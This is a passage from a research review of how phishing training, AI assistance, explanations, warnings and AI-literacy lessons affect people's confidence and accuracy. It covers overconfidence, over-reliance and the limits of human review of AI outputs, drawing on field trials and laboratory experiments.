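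Employees who engaged with the lesson page were also more likely to keep clicking than those who dismissed it. Hydari and colleagues suggest that making a mistake without consequences may have emboldened them, but the logs recorded only behavior, so they can't show whether employees felt that way.

### What click rates leave out

A click rate can fall just because the test email changed. If the San Diego hospital had sent the vacation lure in January and the password lure in December, its click rate would have dropped from about 31% to 2% even if no one had learned anything. Even lures on similar themes differed widely: 7.6% of all recipients clicked on the message about benefits enrolment and 30.8% on the one about vacation policy. Grading emails for difficulty helps, but it is safer to send the same emails at the same time to people with and without training.

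People who don't click on a phishing email haven't necessarily detected it. They may have been on holiday or deleted it unread. Tracking in the university logs showed that recipients opened only about 35% of the emails. People who click haven't necessarily been fooled either, because some follow a link to inspect the site before deciding. For this reason, the second Zurich trial counted a failure only when someone submitted login details. One employee told the interviewers they had been "100% sure" that two of the emails were bad but had opened them anyway.

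The biggest omission in these trials is that none measured how often staff ignored genuine emails, so nobody can calculate a false alarm rate or d′ from them. Suppose staff at an invented company click on 12% of phishing emails and fail to act on 40% of genuine emails that contain a link. After a course, they click on 9% of phishing emails. If their ability to tell the two apart hasn't changed (d′ is still 1.43), they now fail to act on about 47% of the genuine ones. The click report would show a quarter fewer failures, but 65 more of every 1,000 genuine requests would go unanswered. Since genuine messages far outnumber phishing, the course could easily do more harm than good.

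The first Zurich trial recorded some false alarms, because the company checked every email that staff reported. Of 7,191 reported emails that weren't part of the study, 3,531 were harmless and another 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters. Staff therefore often reported genuine email, but these figures don't include the genuine email they left alone, and they don't separate trained from untrained staff.

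### Confidence measured on other people

Neither of the 2025 trials reports how sure employees were of their judgments. Most of the evidence on confidence comes from surveys and laboratory studies in which people judge emails. Wang, Li and Rao (2016), in *Overconfidence in Phishing Email Detection*, showed 600 American internet users 16 emails each, drawn from a pool of phishing and genuine business messages. Participants judged whether each email was phishing and rated their confidence in that judgment from 50% to 100%. At the end, they estimated how many they had got right.

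Participants were right 67% of the time, with an average confidence of 81%. But on average they estimated their score at 68%, which was almost exactly correct. Somoray and Miller found a similar difference between these two measures with deepfake videos, using the same confidence scale, so the 14-point gap between confidence and accuracy is probably due partly to how the confidence question works.

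None of the three measures of confidence predicted accuracy well. Average confidence explained 7.1% of the variation in accuracy between people, self-efficacy 2.5% and estimated scores 1.9%. If self-efficacy and accuracy both follow bell curves, someone in the half of the group with higher self-efficacy would have about a 55% chance of being in the more accurate half. A manager who chose email checkers by asking who felt capable would therefore do only slightly better than by choosing at random.

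Optimistic people and people who knew the companies named in the emails were more confident in their answers but no more accurate. Those who spent longer on the emails were somewhat more confident and considerably more accurate. These are correlations, so they don't show that slowing people down would improve their judgment.

Wang and colleagues compared people with one another, while *Better Beware* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2019) tested whether people's confidence distinguished their own right answers from their wrong ones. In two experiments, participants' confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well (calibration) but distinguished poorly between right and wrong answers (resolution). They were consistently overconfident about phishing emails. They were better calibrated on legitimate emails, except when they claimed complete certainty.

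A high response criterion, meaning a tendency to trust email, can by itself make people overconfident on phishing messages and underconfident on genuine ones. Someone with this tendency might catch 50% of phishing messages and accept 80% of genuine ones. If their confidence averages 75% on both, they are overconfident by 25 points on phishing and underconfident by 5 on genuine email. The difference therefore needn't mean that people think differently about the two kinds of email.

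Canfield and colleagues also looked at participants' home computers in the second experiment. People with better resolution were less likely to have malicious files on them. This makes sense, because someone who knows which of their judgments are unreliable knows when to check with the sender. But the finding is a correlation, and people with better resolution may also differ in general computer skills.

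Together, the field trials and these studies suggest that training barely reduces clicks and that people are overconfident about phishing, but they don't show that training causes the overconfidence. Wang and colleagues gave their participants no training, and the San Diego employees never rated their confidence. The tasks also differed, since Wang's participants were looking for phishing while the San Diego employees were doing their normal work. People may have been just as overconfident before training.

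Even figures from the same people can mislead if they measure different things. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on 53 students in which about 92% misclassified phishing emails, although 89% had said they were confident of recognising them. A confident student who missed only one or two emails would count in both percentages without being badly overconfident. A training vendor's survey showing that customers' staff feel more capable after a course would be even weaker evidence, because it doesn't test their skill.

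The first Zurich trial came closest to linking confidence to clicking. Afterwards, the researchers sent a questionnaire to 1,000 randomly chosen participants and got 151 complete responses. Among those who remembered the lesson page, 43% agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. This might explain why the lesson group did worse, but the untrained half had no lesson page to remember, and the answers were anonymous, so Lain and colleagues couldn't check whether the people who felt safe were the ones who kept clicking.

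Feeling safe is also different from trusting one's own judgment. Someone who believes that the IT department blocks dangerous email may click freely without overestimating their ability to recognise phishing. Interviews in the second trial revealed this belief and another. One employee thought the lesson page was a security feature that had stopped a real attack. Another claimed never to have received a real phishing email at work, only tests, and had failed two of those. An employer could find out whether training causes such beliefs by asking trained and untrained staff the same questions and matching their answers to how they handled the emails.

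### Confidence and reporting

Employers have a reason to want confident staff, because people who doubt their own judgment may delete a suspicious email instead of reporting it. A company can block an attack for everyone once a few people report it. Lain and colleagues estimate from the reporting rates in the first Zurich trial that an attack on 100 employees would bring 8 to 25 reports, probably including one within five minutes. Staff reports identified 252 real phishing campaigns in the last five months of the trial.

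In *The Effects of Group Discussion and Role-playing Training on Self-efficacy*, Chen, Sacre and colleagues (2024) write that some earlier studies found people with higher self-efficacy were more likely to report phishing. This team, separate from the Chen and colleagues who studied synthetic faces, tested two face-to-face courses of about 85 minutes on university staff. In one, employees discussed real phishing emails and their own experiences. In the other, they played hackers and wrote a phishing email to fool another group. Each course had 35 participants, and another 35 people had no training.

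In both trained groups, self-efficacy was significantly higher a week after the course than before it. But the changes did not differ significantly from the change in the control group, which answered the same questions a week apart. Because the groups were small, it remains unclear whether the courses raised self-efficacy. Many participants also started near the top of the scale, so their scores had little room to rise. About a dozen trained participants rated themselves lower afterwards, one of them after finding out how easy it was to write a convincing phishing email.

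All participants then received three simulated phishing emails, between 20 and 50 days after the first questionnaire.

| | Control | Discussion | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Clicked | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Reported | 18 | 47 | 47 |

The trained groups reported 45% of the emails and the control group reported 17%, a significant difference. There were too few clicks to show whether the courses affected clicking. Everyone knew that tests were coming and had been told to report them, which may be why hardly anyone clicked.

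The large difference in reporting is promising, but staff were not assigned to groups fully at random. The researchers randomly chose which course to hold in each popular time slot, but put people from slots with fewer than eight volunteers into the control group. People who are free at unpopular times may differ in other ways. The study also didn't count reports of genuine emails, so the trained staff may have reported more emails of every kind, not just phishing.

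Greater self-efficacy doesn't seem to explain the extra reports. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, people's self-efficacy a week after the course didn't predict how many emails they reported or how many they avoided clicking, although a weak relationship could easily go undetected among 105 people. The courses may instead have worked by teaching people to forward suspicious emails to the IT team.

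Staff can be confident about reporting an email even when they are unsure whether it is phishing. Wang and colleagues point out that someone who wrongly trusts an email but has little confidence in that judgment may check it before doing any damage. An employer that wants more reports can therefore encourage staff to report any email they are unsure about, as Lain and colleagues recommend, if it can handle the false alarms. At the Zurich researchers' partner company, software sorted most of the reported emails, leaving the IT department only about 1.5 a day to examine.

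## Experiments on people who answer with AI assistance

Employees who take a phishing course judge each email themselves, but people who work with a chatbot get an answer while they are judging, so their results depend partly on the chatbot. Assisted skill is how well someone does with the AI's help, and unaided skill is how well they do alone. Help can raise assisted skill and confidence while leaving unaided skill unchanged or lowering it.

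### Law-school logic problems with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Each problem appeared beside a ChatGPT window running GPT-4o, and participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message before answering. They rated their confidence in every answer on a 100-step slider and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right.

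The ChatGPT users got 12.98 problems right on average, compared with 9.45 in the norm group. That group was 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without help in a study by Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths. The ChatGPT users thought they had got 16.50 right, an overestimate of about three and a half problems, which Fernandes and colleagues round to four. In their statistical model, the bias towards overestimation was about twice as high with ChatGPT (0.45) as in the norm group (0.23).

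A historical comparison group can't establish that, because Jansen's participants took the test years earlier and answered a differently worded question. Only the new group was asked to estimate its score "using the AI". Fernandes and colleagues therefore ran the study again with 452 people, 207 of whom worked without AI, and promised a bonus for accurate estimates.

| | People | Problems right | Own estimate | Overestimate |
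|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, with ChatGPT | 246 | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.5 |
| Replication, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.8 |
| Replication, without AI | 207 | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.9 |

In the replication, ChatGPT users scored 3.6 points higher than people without AI and estimated their scores 3.5 points higher, so both groups were about equally overconfident. The model's bias figure for people without AI was now 0.75, which means the unaided groups in the two studies differed from each other more than either differed from the ChatGPT users. The replication doesn't support Koch's (2026) claim in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, that the gap between real and estimated scores widens with AI.

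In the replication, Fernandes and colleagues excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI but only 5 of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. If they removed mainly careless guessers from the unaided group, the rest may have scored better than a typical unaided group would.

The confidence ratings for individual answers show a similar pattern. In the replication, average confidence works out at about 85 with ChatGPT and 75 without, while accuracy was 67% and 49%. If the slider is read as a percentage, the ChatGPT users were overconfident by 18 points and the others by 27. Resolution was poor in both groups. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right answer had the higher confidence only about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without, counting ties as half.

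Other answers from the original study suggest that much of the ChatGPT users' error may have come from overestimating ChatGPT. Before the task, they thought they would solve 11.6 problems without AI, and their estimate was the same afterwards. But they thought ChatGPT would have solved 17.7 by itself, when it averaged 13.65. A few impossible answers above 20 probably inflated the 17.7 estimate, though the quarter of users with the highest scores, whose answers varied little, estimated 18.0. If ChatGPT had solved 17 problems, people who copied its answers and guessed that they had solved 17 would have been right.

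Fernandes and colleagues classed 59% of the participants as highly trusting, often because they pasted the question into the AI and took its answer. Such copying may also explain why the usual Dunning–Kruger pattern faded in their model when people used AI. If most people submit the same answers, their scores bunch together, leaving little difference in performance for them to notice.

### AI literacy and self-assessment

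Participants who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more. The correlation was .21 in the original study and .20 in the replication, so self-rated understanding explained about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Participants' self-rated understanding was unrelated to how many problems they solved.

Nobody took an AI course in either study, so this finding is not a warning against such courses. Participants rated their own AI literacy in a 31-item questionnaire after the task. In the studies Verí pooled, such ratings had almost no relation to tested knowledge. People who rate their AI literacy generously may simply rate their performance generously too. A comparison with unaided participants could have tested this, but Fernandes and colleagues didn't give that group the literacy questionnaire. The same correlation would appear if technically minded participants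 had been just as overconfident without AI.

### Explanations that raise confidence

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. The 27 participants solved up to 16 visual puzzles, working out the missing panel in a pattern. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could revise their answer and confidence after seeing each one. The explanation was either a written rationale from a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the puzzle that most influenced the AI.

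| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

People became 13 points more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but they became more confident only after seeing the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy further. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that the explanation's effect depended on whether the AI was right, although 27 people are too few to rule that out.

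Confidence rose by only a fifth of a point, and the explanation may not have caused all of that rise. People may become surer of an answer just by considering it again. The explanation always came last, and nobody looked at the puzzle a third time without one, so there was no way to tell how much of the rise came from the explanation.

Confidence could also keep people from using good advice. Cohen and colleagues told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so most would probably have done better by copying it. Yet when the AI's answer differed from theirs, their odds of switching to it were 42% lower for each extra point of initial confidence. Someone who is wrongly sure may therefore reject correct advice from an AI.

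Length alone may make an explanation more convincing. Koch describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) in which 301 people saw language-model answers with explanations of different styles. Longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence was in the AI rather than in themselves, but an overseer who approves an answer because its explanation is long makes the same mistake in both cases.

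Explanations can also help. Cohen and colleagues ran two more experiments, one with 100 people on visual puzzles and one with 80 on LSAT problems. They randomly assigned 20 people to each kind of support and chose the items so that the AI was right on six out of ten. The table shows how often people accepted the AI's right answers and corrected its wrong ones.

| | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
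|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the LSAT problems, people who saw the AI's explanation accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so the explanation improved their judgment rather than just increasing their trust. On the puzzles, the kinds of support didn't differ significantly in their effects. A plausible reason is that a description of a visual pattern is harder to verify than a verbal argument, which a reader can check line by line against the problem's text. Koch also cites work by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations that made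 clear how human and model reasoning differ improved people's judgment of their own ability.

These later experiments measured trust, clarity and understanding, but not people's confidence in their own answers, so they can't show whether the LSAT explanations made people more confident than their improved accuracy justified.

### Eight styles of advice

In *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), 98 participants judged 40 factual claims as true or false, said whether they were unsure, somewhat sure or very sure, and could then ask for advice worded in one of eight styles. One style gave the key fact, another gave step-by-step reasoning, and a third used probing questions, such as "How are Nike and ASICS connected?" for the claim that Phil Knight, a founder of Nike, had created ASICS. Two styles were designed to mislead people or make them distrust the advice.

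Accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% after it. Confidence rose with all eight styles of advice, including the three that did not significantly improve accuracy. Probing questions showed no sign of improving accuracy at all. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that advice can make people more certain without improving their judgment.

The experiment is suggestive, but its comparison between styles is weak. The researchers paired each style with its own five claims, so a style may have done badly because its claims were hard. As with the visual puzzles, no group reconsidered its answers without advice. The researchers also wrote the advice themselves, so the results concern styles an AI might use, not the behaviour of an actual AI system.

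Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. The style they liked best surrounded the relevant fact with distracting context and had no significant effect on accuracy. Advice containing deliberate absurdities, such as the claim that noble gases have a "noble and mild nature in society", usually still included the fact people needed. It raised accuracy by 18 points, but participants didn't rank it highly.

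### Taking credit for outside help

Someone who solves a problem with help may later remember solving it alone, or may feel that the answer was obvious. In *Harder Than You Think*, Fisher and Oppenheimer studied this mistake in eight experiments with 2,440 people, using tasks that tested general knowledge, memory for events and problem solving. People judged their own ability more accurately when the help came after a delay or when they had to actively choose to receive it.

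People notice help more easily when the answer is delayed or when they have to ask for it. Suppose someone is trying to name the capital of Australia. If the answer appears at once, they recognise "Canberra" and can't tell whether they would have remembered it. If it appears after half a minute of failed attempts, they know they wouldn't have, at least not quickly. Asking for help has a similar effect because people have to admit that they need it. A chatbot that displays its answer next to the question removes both the delay and the need to ask.

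Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, looked for this kind of misplaced credit in a more open-ended task. Participants wrote plans for four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat, and rated their confidence in planning each one before and after writing. In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to see ChatGPT's advice. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to see advice on the second and third events or no advice at all.

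The results of the second study are weaker than Colombatto and colleagues' conclusion that advice causes people's self-confidence to rise. Average self-confidence after planning was the same with and without advice (p = .999). The two conditions differed in how closely people's later confidence followed their earlier confidence, but that difference was only just significant (p = .042). The table shows what this difference implies, in standard deviations from the average.

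| Confidence before planning | Afterwards, no advice | Afterwards, with advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 below average | 0.79 below | 0.68 below |
| Average | average | average |
| 1 above average | 0.79 above | 0.68 above |

Advice slightly raised the self-confidence of people who had started out doubtful and slightly lowered that of people who had started out sure, and the average did not rise. Advice also raised people's confidence in the AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so they correctly gave it at least some of the credit. By the fourth event, which everyone planned alone, having seen advice made no difference to people's confidence in themselves.

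The effect on the plans was clearer. People with advice covered 55.5% of the steps in a model plan, compared with 43.5% for people without it. The researchers had removed three important steps from each piece of advice as planted errors, which are known mistakes inserted to measure how many of them people catch. People with advice included only 17.9% of these missing steps, but people without it included 24.7%, even though the best plan for each event earned a $10 bonus.

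According to Koch, a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed, and continued to do so after the AI was gone. Feedback on their answers reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The AI in Colombatto and colleagues' study stated no confidence level and gave advice on only two events, which may explain why nothing carried over.

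Feedback also helped people decide when to use a simpler aid than AI. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* reports two experiments in which people could set reminders instead of relying on memory. When people predicted their performance and then learned how they had done, their confidence became better calibrated and they made better decisions about when to set a reminder. Predictions without feedback didn't significantly reduce the bias. Setting reminders is very different from checking an AI's reasoning, but the result fits the idea that people need evidence of what they can do alone.

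### Judging news with and without a chatbot

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab, is the clearest attempt to separate assisted from unaided skill. It tested 67 people in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four headline-image pairs were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, and judged them again. They then judged new pairs alone. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, could search the web, and tried to persuade people of the right answer.

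Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 points. Unaided judgments made straight afterwards were 15.3 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0 (95% interval roughly 7 to 24 points). The accuracy of judgments at the start of each session fell by 6.8 points, which could be chance, as the interval runs from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7.

Almost all of the decline in accuracy after people used the chatbot was on fake items. Accuracy on real items stayed about the same, so this looks like a loss of discernment and not just a higher threshold for calling an item fake.

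It is much less certain that the chatbot caused the decline. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that no group judged news for a month without it. People may have been tired by the last part of a 40-minute session and bored by the third session. The smaller decline at the start of sessions is as consistent with tiredness and boredom as with dependence on the chatbot. The results are better evidence that a month of these conversations didn't teach people to spot fakes. The same team's earlier paper, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025), reported a similar result from a single session with 80 people. Their accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% with the chatbot and returned to 60% on new items without it.

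Koch describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which 994 students practised school mathematics with AI tutors based on GPT-4. This experiment included the missing comparison group. Students with a basic chatbot did 48% better than the control group during practice but 17% worse in later tests without AI. A version with safeguards for learning raised practice scores by 127% and greatly reduced the harm to later test scores. AI assistance can therefore lower unaided skill, depending on how the assistant is designed.

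Rani and colleagues collected confidence ratings from 0% to 100% but report results only for accuracy. MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, a summary of the project, adds that the chatbot often made people more confident about the item they were discussing. Neither account reports whether they also became more confident about the new items they judged alone, so it is unclear whether their confidence diverged from their unaided skill.

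Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 participants as people who began sceptical and came to feel that the AI was teaching them. One wrote in week 4 that the AI had taught them to cross-check several credible sources. The researchers say that this group's actual performance declined, but the decline they report is for all participants together. The test may also not have measured what these people had learned, because it showed them a headline and an image rather than a set of sources to compare.

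The style of conversation may also affect learning. On fake items, guiding questions in chatbot conversations correlated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation (−.18, which could be chance) and higher accuracy afterwards (.29). If that pattern is real, Sabouri and colleagues' probing questions might have looked better in a later test without advice. But Rani and colleagues examined 21 conversational strategies, so at least a few such correlations would probably appear by chance.

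### Using AI to check AI

An overseer may use one AI system to help check another, for example by asking a chatbot to look for errors in a report that a different system wrote. The experiments give some reason to expect better results from this than from the overseer working alone. But the relevant comparison may be with accepting the AI's answer without human review, and Fernandes and colleagues' participants scored slightly lower on average than ChatGPT did by itself.

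Whether a person adds anything depends on how accurate the AI already is. Let p be the share of its answers that are right, a the share of those that the person accepts, and r the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects. Then:

accuracy of the person with the AI = pa + (1 − p)r

A person improves on the AI's accuracy, p, only if p is below r ÷ (1 − a + r), where a is the share of the AI's right answers that the person keeps and r is the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects. Cohen and colleagues' participants had a = 0.892 and r = 0.475 on the LSAT problems with the AI's explanations, which puts the limit at about 81%. The AI was right 60% of the time, and the participants' final answers were right 72.5% of the time. If they behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, their final answers would be right about 87% of the time, because the right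 answers they overruled would far outnumber the wrong answers they corrected. With written explanations on the visual puzzles, the limit is only 51%.

In practice, people would probably overrule a more accurate AI less often, and its remaining errors might be harder to find. An overseer can also send a doubtful answer for further review instead of replacing it, and catching one dangerous error may be worth many unnecessary reviews. But the overseer's confidence would be a poor guide to which answers need review if its resolution were as low as in Fernandes and colleagues' studies. Cohen and colleagues applied a different rule to their puzzle data, accepting the AI's answer when the AI strongly favoured one option and otherwise keeping the person's answer. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%, but they calculated it from existing answers and didn't test the rule on new people.

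A checking system can also make an overseer less likely to find the errors the system misses, as the advice with missing steps did for event planners. The danger is greatest when the checker and the system under review tend to miss the same things, because the overseer may then treat their agreement as two independent opinions. None of these experiments gave people a second AI to check the first, so they don't show how much confidence such agreement adds or whether people adjust for shared errors.

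The participants were also mostly members of the public working on short tasks, without the lessons some employers use to reduce over-reliance. In Cohen and colleagues' later experiments, the AI was wrong on four items out of ten, so people had far more reminders that it could fail than someone overseeing a system that errs once in a thousand outputs would get.

The MIT experiment came closest to the overseer's task, because its chatbot helped people judge images that other AI systems had generated. But before it began, Rani and colleagues tested the chatbot on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong, so following the chatbot was always the right choice in the experiment. In conversations that began with a person's mistaken judgment, the person corrected it 81% of the time. Keeping the six items would have shown how often the chatbot could talk people out of a correct judgment, and how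 sure they felt afterwards.

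## Experiments on preparing people to catch AI errors

Few people in those experiments had been prepared for the AI's mistakes. Other researchers have tried to prepare people with lessons, practice, warnings or extra arguments, and then counted how often those people accepted wrong advice. In these studies, rejecting wrong advice is a hit and rejecting correct advice is a false alarm. Over-reliance is therefore 100% minus the hit rate, and under-reliance is the false alarm rate.

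### Lessons and practice

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a short lesson with 36 pupils in their last year at Estonian high schools. They randomly assigned some pupils to read about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. The others read only a general introduction. Everyone then saw eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT, and chose either that answer or another. Four of ChatGPT's answers were wrong.

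Across both groups, pupils accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers. One puzzle asked which of several objects was the heaviest. ChatGPT's working gave one object a weight of minus 200 grams, but 19 of the 36 pupils accepted its answer.

| | Pupils | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′ | c | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 17 | 44.1% | 19.1% | 0.73 | 0.51 | 3.67 |
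| Lesson | 19 | 51.3% | 36.8% | 0.37 | 0.15 | 3.58 |

The lesson group rejected slightly more wrong advice, but that difference could easily be chance. It also rejected nearly twice as much right advice, and that difference was significant. The d′ and c columns, calculated from the group averages, suggest that the lesson made pupils more suspicious and, if anything, less able to tell right advice from wrong.

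Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson caused a general aversion to ChatGPT, because aversion should also have reduced over-reliance. Their sample is too small to support that argument. The 95% interval for the change in over-reliance runs from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. If the lesson had left d′ at 0.73 and only made pupils more willing to reject advice, over-reliance would have fallen by about 21 points, which is within that interval. The interval also includes reductions large enough to be useful. Two earlier experiments that Puppart and Aru cite, by Chiang and Yin and by Morrill and Noetel, found that short texts reduced over-reliance on other AI systems.

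Pupils' confidence in their answers did not differ significantly between the groups. But right after reading the text, the lesson group agreed more strongly that it had left them better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely (3.42 on a four-point scale, against 2.77). A school that evaluated the lesson with that question would have called it a success, even though the same pupils went on to reject more than a third of ChatGPT's correct answers.

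When pupils rejected wrong advice, they usually still didn't choose the correct answer. They chose it in 22 of 69 cases (32%), while picking at random from the four options would have given 25%. Pupils who took longer over wrong advice accepted less of it, but the same was true of right advice, so slowing down didn't clearly help.

A longer lesson with practice had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils, mostly aged 13 to 15, at a French middle school. Seventy-six attended a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail. In small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, these pupils and 40 others who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but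 half of the prompts left out important information, so the chatbot was likely to give a vague or incomplete answer.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Poor prompts accepted | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Good prompts accepted | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Follow-up questions after accepting a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Final score out of 20 | 10.29 | 11.38 |

The clearest result is the increase in follow-up questions, which can help an overseer find an error that wasn't obvious in the first answer. Workshop pupils' judgments of whether an answer was correct also followed the quality of the prompt more closely. But Clerc and colleagues didn't collect the conversations, to protect privacy, so they inferred the quality of an answer from the type of prompt and never checked whether a pupil had caught a particular error.

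It is less certain that the workshop improved discernment. The pupils' d′ for telling good prompts from poor ones was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, and the interval around the difference runs from about −0.1 to 0.6. Clerc and colleagues found no difference in response bias, but they measured it with β, which equals e raised to the power d′ × c. β can therefore stay the same when d′ rises and c falls. The group averages in the table give a β of about 1.2 or 1.3 for both groups, but c is 0.62 without the workshop and 0.35 with it. The workshop therefore probably made pupils more willing to reject prompts of either kind.

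The school used timetables to decide which classes took the workshop, so those classes may have been better at science to begin with. Also, 27 workshop pupils missed the test. These problems cast more doubt on the one-point difference in scores than on the doubling of follow-up questions.

Pupils rated their confidence before each query, but Clerc and colleagues don't report whether the workshop changed those ratings. The workshop barely changed pupils' answers to a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI. Final scores had almost no correlation with those answers (.01) or with answers to a questionnaire about how well pupils monitored their own thinking (.04). The French pupils' decisions improved but their descriptions of themselves did not, which is the reverse of what happened in Estonia. The practice the French pupils got may explain the difference, but so may the length of their lesson,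 which was about thirty times longer, their younger age, or the different task they did.

Practice with feedback failed in the Delft study, *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024). In it, 234 people judged whether hotel reviews came from real guests, with help from an AI that highlighted the words behind its verdict. Three groups first "debugged" the AI on eight reviews. They marked its verdicts as right or wrong, corrected its highlights, and learned after each review what they had missed. A fourth group had no practice.

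The practice made people rely on the AI less, without improving their use of its advice or their estimates of its accuracy. A likely reason is that the AI was wrong on half of the practice reviews but only a fifth of those in the main task, so the practice gave people good reason to expect too many errors. He and colleagues chose the lower accuracy to encourage a critical attitude, but people who saw the AI's weaknesses early came to underestimate it.

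This study can't show whether confidence changed separately from accuracy. For individual reviews, He and colleagues counted the correct answers that people marked "very confident", a number that rises if people become either more accurate or more confident. They also asked people to estimate their score, but analysed only how far off the estimates were, so overestimating by two counts the same as underestimating by two.

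### Warnings and instructions to be sceptical

A warning is much easier to provide than a course, and most chatbots already carry one. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested a strong warning in four experiments at Paderborn University and online, with 131 people in total. Participants sorted geometric shapes into two types or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. They worked alone in the first session and with advice in the second. The advice supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had written it. It was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45%, and finally 90% again.

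All participants heard that the AI was good at the task but made some errors. One group also heard that human intuition was useful for spotting errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

| | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 54.0% | 55.8% |
| Right advice rejected | 14.1% | 14.9% |
| Gain in d′ from having advice | 0.89 | 0.85 |

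TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from the research centre behind the study, reports that calling for scepticism tends to worsen performance, but the table suggests that it had almost no effect. The d′ for telling wrong advice from right, calculated from the rejection rates, was 1.19 with the sceptical instruction and 1.17 without it. The best evidence of harm is that the sceptical group benefited slightly less from right advice, though wrong advice hurt both groups about equally. Only one of the four experiments favoured the sceptical instruction.

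People's reported trust in the AI also didn't match their behavior. They reported less trust and more distrust after the AI's accuracy fell to 60% and then 45%, but not after the first drop to 75%. When the accuracy recovered, their reported trust did not, even though they performed as well with the advice as they had at the start.

Peters and Scharlau also asked people to rate their certainty on every image, but left those ratings out of their analysis. The experiments therefore can't show whether the instruction made people less sure of their answers, or more sure because they now believed they were checking.

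A warning may work better next to the advice than before the task begins. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) randomly assigned 400 online workers to see ordinary advice from GPT-4o or one of three modified versions. One version added a reminder to verify the information, another highlighted words the model had been uncertain about, and the third gave an argument for an answer without stating the answer. Each person answered two difficult LSAT problems and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars, first alone and then with advice. Half of the advice on the LSAT problems was good and half was bad.

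The table covers the LSAT problems on which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. The d′ and c columns are calculated from the published rates.

| | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 44% | 34% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Reminder to verify | 56% | 29% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Answer left implicit | 63% | 42% | 0.53 | −0.06 |

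The highlighting had the effect that Puppart and Aru found, making people reject more of both the wrong and the right advice. The reminder did better with both kinds of advice. It was the only version that significantly improved Bo and colleagues' measure of appropriate reliance, which is the share of right advice people accept divided by the share of wrong advice they accept.

That result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because its p-value was .04 and Bo and colleagues ran a dozen such tests without correcting for the number. The reminder didn't significantly improve appropriate reliance in the jar task or final accuracy on the LSAT problems. The researchers also expect people to stop noticing a fixed reminder if they see it every day.

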